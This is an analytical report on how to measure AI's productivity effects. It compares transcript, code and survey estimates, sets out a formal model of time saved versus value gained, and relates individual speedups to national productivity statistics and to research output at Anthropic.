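The bound is soft because the staff also used AI outside Claude Code and could have gained more there, though METR thinks this unlikely. METR also asked several of them at the end of the day how many times faster Claude Code had made them. All their answers were lower than the model's estimates from their transcripts, whereas users in the 2025 trial overestimated AI's help.

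Anthropic applied a similar method to 100,000 Claude.ai conversations covering many occupations. Claude estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. It estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80%. These estimates leave out time spent checking or refining the output outside the chat, or continuing the work in another conversation, which Anthropic acknowledges would reduce the saving.

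Leaving out checking time could greatly inflate the estimated saving. If AI saves 80% of the time on a 90-minute task, the task takes 18 minutes. Spending another 30 minutes checking the result would reduce the saving to 47%, and 72 minutes of checking would eliminate it. In one extreme example, users finished curriculum materials in 11 minutes that Claude estimated would take 4.5 hours by hand. A careful teacher would probably need more than 11 minutes to read them.

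Anthropic also found that Claude gave similar estimates when researchers reworded the question, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. As with METR's survey, this shows that the estimates are consistent, not that they are accurate. The test against recorded times covered only software tasks and only how long they take without AI, so nobody has checked Claude's estimates for legal work or teaching. Anthropic notes that randomized trials have usually found smaller savings, between 14% and 56%, and in one case a loss. The trials may have included work that the chats leave out or tested older models.

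### Estimates from finished code

Epoch AI used pull requests instead of transcripts. It studied 41 core contributors to the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three language models estimate how long an engineer without AI would need to make each accepted change. It took the median estimate for each change and divided the hours evenly among the days on which the contributor had saved parts of it.

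In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of contributors' working days contained changes that would have taken at least 24 hours by hand. The share was 2.0% a year earlier, but that was just two of the 101 working days in the data. It was about 1% in the next two quarters and 5.1% in early 2026. The share of days with at least 12 hours of estimated work also rose, from 7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25%, so the trend does not depend on the 24-hour threshold.

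The number of hours is much less certain than the trend. The three models ranked the changes in almost the same order, but for a typical change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimates were double the true figures, a day with 24 estimated hours would contain 12 hours of work, which a determined engineer could do by hand. Contributors may also have prepared a change over several days and saved it on one, which would make that day look impossibly productive. Epoch AI has no record of contributors' working hours, so it cannot check this, and it warns that METR's validation does not carry over to Epoch AI's method.

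Even the trend could have other causes. For example, if agents write longer code for the same feature, the models may count the extra code as extra work. Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently.

### Which estimates deserve the most weight

A randomized trial is stronger evidence of how much time is saved than any of these sources. The table ranks them by how much of the comparison comes from records instead of guesses.

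| Source | Time without AI | Human time with AI | What it can best establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, transcripts | Model's estimate, checked against 34 human ones | Logged, except for silent work | A rough ceiling on time saved, for seven people |
| Epoch AI, Codex | Middle estimate of three models | Not recorded | Growth in output per working day |
| Anthropic, conversations | Claude's estimate, checked on software tasks | Claude's estimate, chat only | Which tasks probably save more time than others |
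| METR, survey | Respondent's guess | Respondent's guess | What users believe about speed and value |
| Vella and Blincoe | No hours, only "more" or "less" | No hours, only "more" or "less" | Which activities seem to take more or less time |
| Anthropic, staff survey | Respondent's guess | Respondent's guess | How one company's staff use Claude |

The order would change for other questions. A transcript doesn't show whether someone would have done the work without AI or how much the work was worth, so a well-worded survey is better for those questions. METR's survey also ranks above Anthropic's because METR asked about value in several ways and checked the answers for consistency.

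### How to calibrate them

METR suggests testing the transcript method in a randomized trial. Random assignment should make the tasks done with AI and those done without it take about the same time by hand on average. If the model estimated that the average task done with AI would take 200 minutes by hand, but developers took only 100 minutes on the average task done without it, the model's estimates would be about double the true time. The trial should let people work on several tasks at once, because METR's earlier design had them complete one at a time and may have missed gains from running agents in parallel.

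METR finds it increasingly hard to recruit developers who will do half their work without AI. An easier step would be to give models the finished code from tasks that people have already done by hand and timed, then compare the models' time estimates with the recorded times. Screen recordings could also show how much time people spend reading AI output without typing. Together, these steps would test both halves of the transcript formula, though neither would show how much AI speeds people up.

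To calibrate a survey, researchers need both measured and reported gains from the same people. METR knows of only one study with both, its own first trial, in which developers overestimated the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. Subtracting 40 points from other surveys' estimates would be a mistake because the gap comes from 16 developers using early-2025 tools.

Better surveys would help in the meantime. Redwood Research wants AI companies to publish the exact wording of their survey questions and say how long people spent answering, and would prefer a third party to run the surveys. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more realistically than users do. It also suggests asking people what payment they would accept to lose AI for a month, then actually taking it away from some of them, so that people have a reason to answer carefully.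 It also wants to survey the same people again to see whether the gain they report in March 2027 matches the 2.5 times they predicted.

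## Why do time saved and value gained differ?

Respondents to METR's survey in early 2026 reported a much larger gain in speed than in value. Both answers could be right, because people who get a faster tool also change what they work on. Someone who can now build a small website in an hour will build some that they would not have bothered with before. How much more productive AI has made this person depends on which tasks the calculation includes.

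*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), a short mathematical note published by METR, uses a model to describe the difference between time saved and value gained. In the model, a person divides a fixed number of hours among tasks, choosing the mix that produces the most value. AI then makes some tasks faster, and the person chooses again. "Old tasks" are what they did on a typical day before AI. "New tasks" are what they do on a typical day with AI available, including anything they still do by hand.

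In the formulas below, one unit of a task takes *t*⁰ hours without AI and *t*¹ hours with it. The person did *x*⁰ units of the task before and does *x*¹ now. The value of all the work together is *u*, and Σ sums over all tasks.

| Kind of uplift | Question | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| On old tasks | How many times faster could the person do their old work? | Σ*t*⁰*x*⁰ ÷ Σ*t*¹*x*⁰ |
| On new tasks | How many times longer would their present work take without AI? | Σ*t*⁰*x*¹ ÷ Σ*t*¹*x*¹ |
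| In value | How many times more valuable is their present work than their old work? | *u*(*x*¹) ÷ *u*(*x*⁰) |

The value formula needs a countable quantity, such as profit or the number of papers. Where there is none, Cunningham and Whitfill compare hours. They take the time a person would need without AI to produce work as good as what they produce with AI, and divide it by the time the work takes with AI.

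### Why the gain in value lies in between

Under the model's assumptions, the three kinds of uplift always come in the same order:

*uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks*

Suppose someone's old tasks filled an eight-hour day and now take five hours, an uplift of 1.6 on old tasks. They could do 1.6 times as much of everything in the same eight hours and produce 1.6 times the value. If they choose a different mix, they must consider it at least as good, so their gain in value is at least 1.6.

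Now suppose the new tasks also take eight hours with AI but would take 20 without it, an uplift of 2.5. Before AI, the person could have done 40% of each new task in a day and produced 40% of today's value. They chose their old tasks instead, so those must have been worth at least that much. AI has therefore multiplied the value of a day's work by at most 2.5.

This result comes from the economics of prices and goes back to a 1924 paper by Konüs. When bread gets cheaper, the saving on a household's old shopping list understates the benefit, because the household can now switch to eating more bread. The saving on its new list overstates the benefit, because the household would not have bought so much bread at the old price. The model uses hours in place of money.

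### Three worked examples

METR illustrates the model with a software engineer who works eight hours a day and takes an hour to finish a document or a pull request. Before AI, the engineer finishes four of each a day. AI then halves the time for a pull request but does not help with documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests a day.

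With AI, the old tasks would take six hours instead of eight, so uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 6, a gain of 33%. The new tasks take eight hours but would have taken 12 without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 12 ÷ 8, a gain of 50%. METR assumes that value is the square root of documents times pull requests, so value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, a gain of 41%.

The three figures differ much more when the speedup is larger. In METR's second version, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. In a third example, someone spends four hours coding and four hours on other work, and coding becomes four times faster. The table uses the same formula for value throughout.

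| What AI speeds up | Daily output before | Daily output with AI | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, 2 times | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| Pull requests, 5 times | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| Coding, 4 times | 4 units of other work, 4 of code | 4 units of other work, 16 of code | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.50 |

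The square root implies that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. Other assumptions are possible, and a different elasticity changes both how the person spends their time and how much they gain, as the next table shows for the person whose coding became four times faster.

| Elasticity of substitution | Hours spent coding with AI | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
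|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (every unit of code needs a unit of other work) | 1.6 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.60 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 1.60 | 2.50 | 3.40 |

When code is useless without other work, people spend fewer hours coding once coding gets faster, and all three measures give similar results. The measures differ widely when code can easily replace other work, and people then spend most of the day coding. So if programmers spend less time coding after it becomes faster, other work is probably limiting their output, and their gain in value is likely to be close to their uplift on old tasks.

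### What can break the order

The argument depends on people knowing how much AI speeds up each task. METR notes that people divide their time according to the speedup they believe in, and the developers in its first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had not.

Uplift on new tasks can even fall below uplift on old tasks if people are wrong about where AI helps most. Suppose the engineer whose pull requests take half as long with AI wrongly believes that it helps even more with documents, and spends six hours on documents and two on pull requests. They finish six documents and four pull requests, which would have taken ten hours without AI. Uplift on new tasks is 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25, less than the 1.33 on old tasks. The gain in value, √24 ÷ 4 ≈ 1.22, is lower than both.

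People may also spend time on AI for reasons unrelated to their current output, such as learning to use an agent they expect to need next year. And employees may not prioritise what their employer values most. Someone may choose to supervise an agent because they find it more pleasant than writing a report, even when the report matters more.

Measured uplift also depends on how researchers divide work into tasks, and METR points out that there is no standard way to do this. If a researcher makes twelve versions of a chart instead of one, the work could count as one task or twelve. Counting it as twelve makes the uplift on new tasks look far larger.

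Finally, the argument assumes that doing twice as much of everything doubles the value. If it raises value by only 41%, the engineer in the first example gains 19% in value, less than the 33% on old tasks. The definition based on hours avoids this problem because the engineer would still need 41% more time to produce equally valuable work without AI, which is still between 33% and 50%.

### Cadillac tasks

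Some tasks take so long by hand that nobody does them until AI makes them quick. METR calls such a task a "Cadillac task" when it adds little value. One example METR mentions is an interactive dashboard that a researcher builds for their data.

Suppose the dashboard takes 40 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI, and the researcher considers it worth 5 hours of their ordinary work. They would never have built it by hand. With AI, they give up 2 hours of ordinary work for something worth 5, so they gain 3 hours, even though AI made the task 38 hours shorter. If they spend the other 38 hours of a 40-hour week as before, their uplift on new tasks is (38 + 40) ÷ 40 = 1.95, but their uplift in value is (38 + 5) ÷ 40 ≈ 1.08.

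Cunningham and Whitfill explain the gap with a demand curve, which shows how often a person would do a task at each possible cost in hours. As AI lowers the cost from *t*⁰ to *t*¹, the gain in value, measured in hours of other work, is the area under the curve between those two costs. It lies between two simple estimates:

*(t⁰ − t¹) × old quantity ≤ gain ≤ (t⁰ − t¹) × new quantity*

For the dashboard, these limits are 38 × 0 = 0 hours and 38 × 1 = 38 hours, a range too wide to be much use. Most of the curve is flat at zero because the researcher wants the dashboard only if it takes less than 5 hours to build.

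A few such tasks can account for most of an estimated speedup. METR imagines an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week making a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't speed up the rest of the week's work, the uplift on new tasks is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. METR expected many respondents to be in this position and was surprised that their answers on speed and value did not differ more.

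*Formal Uplift*, by Cunningham and Whitfill, describes how one of them began using Claude Code to build personal apps once Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Apps that would once have taken him months now took minutes, but he considers the gain in value modest. Cunningham and Whitfill argue that because he had developed almost no personal software before, it cannot have been worth much to him relative to the time needed to build it.

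If an app would have taken three months to write, the fact that he didn't write it shows only that it was worth less to him than three months of his time. He still built no apps after Cursor and an earlier Claude model had made them quicker to write, which is stronger evidence that they were worth little to him. The longer someone leaves a task undone as it gets quicker to do, the less it can be worth to them, provided they know it has become quicker.

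Some new tasks aren't Cadillac tasks. A biologist who can't program may need a custom analysis for the main result of a paper. If learning to write it would take six months, they will go without it, even if the analysis is worth three months of their time. If AI lets them do it in a day, they gain the equivalent of almost three months. The records would look the same as for the dashboard, with no such work before AI and a huge speedup afterwards. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to ask how much the work was worth.

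### From one person to the whole economy

Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while national productivity grows only modestly. Economists often start from Hulten's theorem when they estimate AI's possible effect on a whole economy. Under this theorem, when one activity becomes slightly more efficient, total output rises by that improvement times the activity's share of total costs. For example, if an activity accounts for 11% of labour costs and becomes 1% faster, total output rises by about 0.11%.

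A large speedup is like many small ones in a row. If the activity keeps the same share of costs throughout, they add up to a logarithm:

*gain in output ≈ share of costs × ln(speedup)*

Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, applied this method to time savings that Claude estimated from 100,000 conversations. They matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US database of what people in each occupation do. Claude also estimated how much of their time workers spend on each task. Tamkin and McCrory then weighted the time savings by wages and assumed no gain for tasks that did not appear in the conversations.

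METR restates the calculation as 0.11 × ln 5, which gives a gain in output of roughly 17%. The 0.11 is the approximate share of the economy's tasks, weighted by wages, for which people regularly use Claude. The 5 is the speedup implied by Claude's estimate of an 80% cut in time.

The gain calculated from the same two numbers also depends heavily on which tasks people choose to do. If they did the same work as before, output per hour would rise by only about 10% (1 ÷ (0.89 + 0.11 ÷ 5) ≈ 1.10). If they kept spending 11% of their time on the faster tasks, all the work they did would have taken 44% longer without AI (0.89 + 0.11 × 5 = 1.44). Hulten's theorem gives a figure in between because it corresponds to an elasticity of 1, like the square root in the engineer's example.

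Tamkin and McCrory spread the gain over ten years, which would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. Software developers account for 19% of the total. Tamkin and McCrory present the calculation as an exercise rather than a forecast because it assumes that everyone adopts AI within the decade and that the models do not improve.

### People also shift tasks within a category

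METR thinks the 17% is probably too high because the O*NET categories are broad. One covers preparing invoices, reports, memos, letters and other documents. Claude may well make some memos five times faster to write, but the calculation applies that speedup to everything in the category.

Suppose an office worker used to spend four hours a week writing two careful memos. With AI, they spend three hours on careful memos, still written by hand, and one hour producing five routine summaries that would have taken an hour each. The worker still spends four hours on documents, and the transcripts show a fivefold speedup, so the method would treat all their document writing as five times faster. But the worker has given up an hour of careful writing for five summaries that nobody had thought worth writing before. METR argues that if enough people behave like this, even an enormous speedup in the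 transcripts could come with almost no gain in value.

Nobody has measured how common such shifts are. They would matter less for a translator with a fixed list of contracts than for a researcher who decides every morning what to write. The conversations are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to bring Claude tasks they expect it to help with.

Anthropic revised the estimate in its Economic Index report of January 2026, which used a million conversations and a million records from businesses that connect their own software to Claude. It discounted each speedup by how often Claude succeeds at the task. It also tried different assumptions about how easily the tasks in a job can substitute for one another.

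| Assumption | Added to yearly US productivity growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Original method (elasticity of 1) | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failed tasks | 1.0–1.2 |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 0.7–0.9 |
| Elasticity of 0.5, allowing for failed tasks | 0.6–0.8 |
| Elasticity of 1.5 | 2.2–2.6 |

The revision is better because it allows for failures, but it counts a failed task only as a smaller saving, when in practice someone may spend an hour finding and fixing the failure. It also keeps the broad O*NET categories, so METR's objection still applies.

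The original estimate of 1.8 points also depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice about how often a task had to appear in the million conversations to count. The researchers set the minimum at 200 conversations because that reproduced their earlier result. If they had set it at 15, the estimate would have been about 5 points a year. The larger sample therefore does not independently confirm the first estimate.

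### What workers report

Surveys of ordinary workers suggest a much smaller effect so far. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* presents a quarterly survey of US adults. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. The share of work hours people spent using it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the share they thought it saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2%.

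By these figures, workers use AI for 6.3 of every 100 hours and save 2.2 hours, so the assisted work would have taken 8.5 hours without AI. That is a speedup of about 1.35 times, compared with the five times that Claude estimated from its conversations. The same calculation for 2024 gives about 1.39, so the time saved has grown because people use AI more, not because each hour of use saves more. However, the figures come from rough self-reports, and workers may not notice time saved if they immediately spend it doing the job more thoroughly.

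*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) finds a similar total. Working time fell by an average of 3.8% among people who had used generative AI in the previous week, equivalent to 1.4% across the whole workforce. About half of users saw almost no change, a small group saved more than 20% of their time, and some took longer than before.

Usage also varies widely between industries. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, published in February 2025, workers in information services used generative AI for 14.0% of their hours and saved 2.6%. In leisure, accommodation and other services, they used it for 2.3% and saved 0.6%. Researchers and programmers may therefore gain a lot while the national average barely changes.

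### What official statistics can detect

Official labour productivity is output divided by hours worked, so it does not depend on anyone's guess about how long work would have taken without AI. But it combines the effects of AI with those of other changes, such as new machines, changes in demand and shifts between industries.

Productivity growth is also a noisy measure. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), US productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. The first estimate had been 3.6%. Growth over the year to that quarter was 2.4%, up from the 2.1% in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

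That routine revision of 0.3 points is about as large as the effect economists are looking for. The share of hours that workers say AI saves rose by 0.6 points in seven quarters, or about 0.3 points a year. Even if workers turned every saved hour into extra output, this would add only about 0.3 points to yearly growth. An effect of 1.8 points a year would be much easier to see, but only if it lasted several years.

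Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026) conclude in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* that two well-known measures do not yet give strong evidence of a high-growth period. They add that the data were similarly mixed early in the 1990s productivity surge.

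Economists try to separate the trend in productivity growth from the noise with a regime-switching model. The version in Abdelrahman and Foerster's San Francisco Fed letter assumes that growth stays near one level for years before shifting to another, and it calculates the probability that the economy is now in a high-growth period. *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (Musalem, 2026), a speech by the president of the St. Louis Fed, puts this probability at 25% for the first quarter of 2026. The strong third quarter came later and would probably raise it, but such a model needs more than one good quarter to detect a new trend.

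A narrower measure, total factor productivity, leaves out growth that comes from using more labour or capital. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* reports that it grew by only 0.07% over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, after adjusting for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. The paper also examines companies' earnings calls, where about 95% of the sentences that mention both AI and productivity refer to future gains.

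Comparing industries can bring researchers somewhat closer to the cause. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that a few industries account for most of the pickup in productivity since late 2022. Productivity grew faster in industries that had adopted more AI, but adoption explained little of the change in how much each industry contributed to the total.

Weak national figures do not prove that AI creates little value. Musalem points out that firms must first spend money on software, training and new processes, so measured productivity can fall before it rises. Resources may also move from an industry that has become more efficient to industries where productivity grows slowly.

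Much of the work that AI makes easier also never appears in output statistics. A personal app that someone builds at home and gives away has no price, so it adds nothing to measured output. A dashboard that a company builds for its own staff adds to output only if it helps the company sell more or work fewer hours. This omission does little harm for Cadillac tasks, because their value is small, but it could hide something important, such as the biologist's analysis, for years.

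### Why studies are hard to combine

Studies of the same person can reach different results and all be correct, because they measure different things. For the person whose coding became four times faster, a trial that timed their old tasks would find an uplift of 1.6, an analysis of their present work would find 2.5, and an accurate survey about value would find 2. The average of these figures would not measure any of the three quantities.

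Real studies mix these quantities. METR estimated time savings from transcripts, and Epoch AI estimated unassisted hours from finished code. Both estimates concern work that people chose to do with AI available, so they are closest to uplift on new tasks. A trial in which everyone does a standard exercise is usually closer to uplift on old tasks. METR's trials probably fall in between, because the developers chose their tasks knowing they might or might not be allowed to use AI.

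Definitions of productivity vary even more widely. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, by Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, examined 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or closely related outcomes. The 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity used a median of five measures. The other 18 studied related outcomes such as satisfaction and stress, which the first 27 mostly left out.

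Time was the most common kind of measure, but researchers measured even task completion time in different ways. Some recorded it in seconds or hours, while others asked participants to rate it on a scale or describe it in interviews. Studies of pull requests variously measured the time until a change was reviewed, approved or merged. As a result, Wittig and colleagues could usually compare only whether time rose or fell, not by how much, and they considered it infeasible to combine the results statistically.

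Results were also more often positive for measures that relied on people's perceptions (71%) than for objective ones (55%). They were positive 81% of the time when researchers reported only a general tendency, compared with 54% when they ran a statistical test. Some survey questions make a negative answer impossible to identify, because a developer who disagrees with a statement such as "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may have noticed no change or may have become slower.

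The gap between perceived and objective results could come from exaggeration or from differences in what people were measuring. A developer who says AI has tripled their speed may be thinking of all their work this month, including the websites, while the experiment timed a bug fix. The review can't separate these explanations. Its percentages also treat several results from the same paper as independent, and papers that use objective measures may cover different tools and tasks from those that measure perceptions.

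Missing context also makes the studies harder to compare. Together, the explicit productivity studies discussed 44 factors that might have influenced their results, such as experience and task complexity, but the median study discussed only one. Nearly half of the 44 appeared in one paper, METR's report on its first trial.

### What a study should record

A study does not have to measure everything, but it needs five kinds of records so that readers can work out which kind of uplift it found.

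| Record | How to collect it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task list | Write down planned tasks before anyone knows whether they may use AI, and finished tasks afterwards | Different work looks like faster work |
| Human time | Log instructing, waiting, checking and repairing, including the time of reviewers | Savings include work that has moved to somebody else |
| Quality | Have people rate the results without knowing which ones involved AI | Faster but worse work counts as a gain |
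| Later repair | Return after several months and count the hours spent on fixing or extending the work | Errors and technical debt look free |
| Value | Ask managers or users what the results were worth, in money, papers or hours of other work | Cadillac tasks count at their full cost by hand |

Researchers should also report which tools participants used, how experienced they were with them and how familiar the work was. Measuring later repairs requires following the work for longer than most studies have. Only six of the 27 explicit productivity studies in the review by Wittig and colleagues were long-term.

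The hardest thing to measure is how long new tasks would take without AI. Random assignment can measure this only if people agree to do some of those tasks by hand, and almost nobody will spend 40 hours on a dashboard for an experiment. Many developers in METR's follow-up trial withheld tasks to avoid having to do them without AI.

Under the model, a simpler question for such tasks is how long, at most, you would have been willing to spend on them without AI. Suppose a developer's planned tasks take 40 hours without AI and 34 with it, including checking and later repair. Uplift on old tasks is 40 ÷ 34 ≈ 1.18. With AI, the developer spends 40 hours on a different mix of tasks that would have taken 62 hours without it, so uplift on new tasks is 62 ÷ 40 = 1.55. The gain in value could be anywhere between 1.18 and 1.55.

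But 20 of those 62 hours are for a dashboard, and the developer would have spent at most 6 hours on it by hand. Its value therefore can't exceed 6 hours of other work. Replacing the 20 with 6 lowers the upper limit to 48 ÷ 40 = 1.20, so the gain in value must be between 18% and 20%. Before the developer builds the dashboard, researchers should ask how many hours the developer would spend on it by hand, because people may value it more once they have it.

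## Do faster coding and reading lead to more or better research?

Research output rarely has a price, so people tend to judge it by what they can count, such as code, papers or citations. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* includes counts of code in its account of how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. According to Fortune (2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and engineers were producing about eight times as much code as before 2025.

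Neither figure measures research. Redwood Research argued in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value.

### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the eightfold figure to estimate how much more research Anthropic's staff produce. The figure compares the average code each active contributor merged per day in the second quarter of 2026 with the average for 2021 to 2024. Kwa estimated the uplift in value, where an uplift of 2 means AI helps as much as if researchers did everything twice as fast.

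The simplest version of the model multiplies two inputs:

*research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)*

Here *β* is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If they produce eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, their research output grows by a factor of 8^*β*. If coding took half their time, the factor is √8, or about 2.8.

Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable. The estimated gain in output depends heavily on this choice. If coding took a third of the time, output would double (8^(1/3) = 2), and if it took a quarter, output would grow by a factor of about 1.7.

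The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. Kwa tried other values with the CES function and found the result hardly changed. The table shows these results and adds a row for an elasticity of 0.25 and a last column for researchers who still spend half their time coding.

| Elasticity | How many times faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Growth in output, Kwa's model | Growth in output if half the time still goes to coding |
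|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | About 270 | 1.5% | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 times | 3.7 times |

Kwa's results are stable because Kwa infers the coding speedup from the amount of code produced. At a low elasticity, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster, so an eightfold increase in code requires an extremely large speedup, and the hours they save let them do more of everything else. At a high elasticity, they code for most of the day, so a much smaller speedup explains the same increase. Output grows by a similar amount in both cases.

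The close agreement is also partly a coincidence. If the amount of code grows by a factor *M*, moving the elasticity *σ* slightly away from 1 changes the logarithm of output by about

*β(1 − β) × [(ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)*

The expression in square brackets is zero when *M* is about 7.4 and 0.08 when *M* is 8. Raising the elasticity from 1 to 1.1 therefore changes the estimate by about 0.2%. If researchers produced 30 times as much code, the same increase would change the estimate by about 6%.

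The weak point is the assumption that researchers divide their time in the best way for research. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for software on GitHub. At that value, coding at Anthropic would have to be about 270 times faster and take up 1.5% of researchers' time. Kwa considers even the figures for an elasticity of 0.5 about as extreme as is reasonable, and concludes that the true value must be at least that high. But the elasticity could be low if researchers write far more code than is useful. In that case, eight times as much code might raise output by only about 26%, as the last column shows.

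### What could bring the gain below two

If researchers did spend half their time coding, their research output would double when the amount of useful code grew fourfold, because √4 = 2. Kwa's simple estimate therefore falls below 2 if the eightfold increase in code is worth less than a fourfold increase in the kind of code they wrote before.

AI may write more lines for the same feature. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed pull requests both with and without AI, and the pull requests where AI was allowed added about 1.83 times as many lines (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the eightfold rise in code per contributor by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, which gives an uplift of about 2.1. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than this. Code per contributor was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of it, and then rose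 to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. But researchers who produce this much code may no longer have time to read it and cut what they don't need.

Like the Cadillac tasks, other code may work well but contribute little to research. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. If AI-written code were 1.5 times as long as necessary, and half of what remained after trimming the excess were nearly useless, the eightfold increase would shrink to about 2.7-fold and output would grow by a factor of only 1.6.

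AI may also speed up important code less than unimportant code. Kwa models this by splitting code into two kinds and finds an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7. Adding the correction for longer code lowers the range to 1.8 to 2.1.

Researchers may also code more than is useful because they enjoy it or their company encourages it, and Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI gets faster.

The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes AI speeds up only coding. If AI made other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.2 instead of 2.8. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Anthropic could settle part of the dispute by publishing how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code they still use a few months later.

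### Why overall progress grows more slowly

In April 2026, Anthropic stated in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks) that AI's effect on the company's overall pace of progress was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling". This statement covers a different quantity from Kwa's estimate, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

AI companies need computing power as well as researchers. Someone who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the chips to run it. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt that combines the two:

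*pace of progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45*

If computing power stays the same, a researcher uplift of 2.83 makes progress 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. The pace was probably further from double in April, when the latest full quarter had 5.8 times as much code. The same calculation for that quarter gives an uplift of 2.4 and progress about 1.6 times as fast.

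Anthropic's statement leaves out growth in computing power because AI did not cause it, but that growth still speeds up progress. Kwa says computing power is tripling every year, which by this formula contributes a factor of about 1.6 a year.

METR has since examined Anthropic from the inside and published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the website Globaia, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI, mostly from helping researchers rather than from working alone.

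That puts AI's own contribution at about 1.7 to 1.8 times, close to the figure from Kwa's model. The agreement only weakly supports the model, because METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup of 1.3 or 3. Researchers also used AI in the earlier period, and AI probably helps most with well-specified tasks.

### More papers per researcher

Most scientists publish papers but not counts of their code. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (physics, mathematics and related fields), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law).

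To detect AI use, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts written before ChatGPT's release and compared the wording of the two versions. They counted an author as an adopter from the first abstract that resembled the rewritten ones. They then compared each adopter's output before and after that date with the output of similar non-adopters. Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN.

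Part of the gain probably comes from easier writing in English. Output rose by 43% to 89%, depending on the archive, among authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, compared with 24% to 46% among authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to someone's first language, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI gave the most help to authors who had found writing in English hardest.

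Faster writing alone can hardly explain the largest gains. If writing took a fifth of the time needed for a paper and AI reduced it to nothing, authors could produce at most 25% more papers (1 ÷ 0.8). A 60% increase would require writing to have taken at least 37% of the time. AI may also have helped with other steps, or authors may have written up results they would otherwise have left unpublished.

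Some of the increase may not come from AI. The method uses a paper to date each researcher's adoption of AI, so every adopter has just finished a paper, which is more likely to happen in a productive period. The detector also misses authors who edit AI text heavily, and it can't identify which co-author used the tool. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase.

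### Are the extra papers any good?

Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of each abstract's writing by the length of its sentences and words. Among papers without signs of AI use, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among papers with signs of AI use, those with more complex writing were less likely to. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference.

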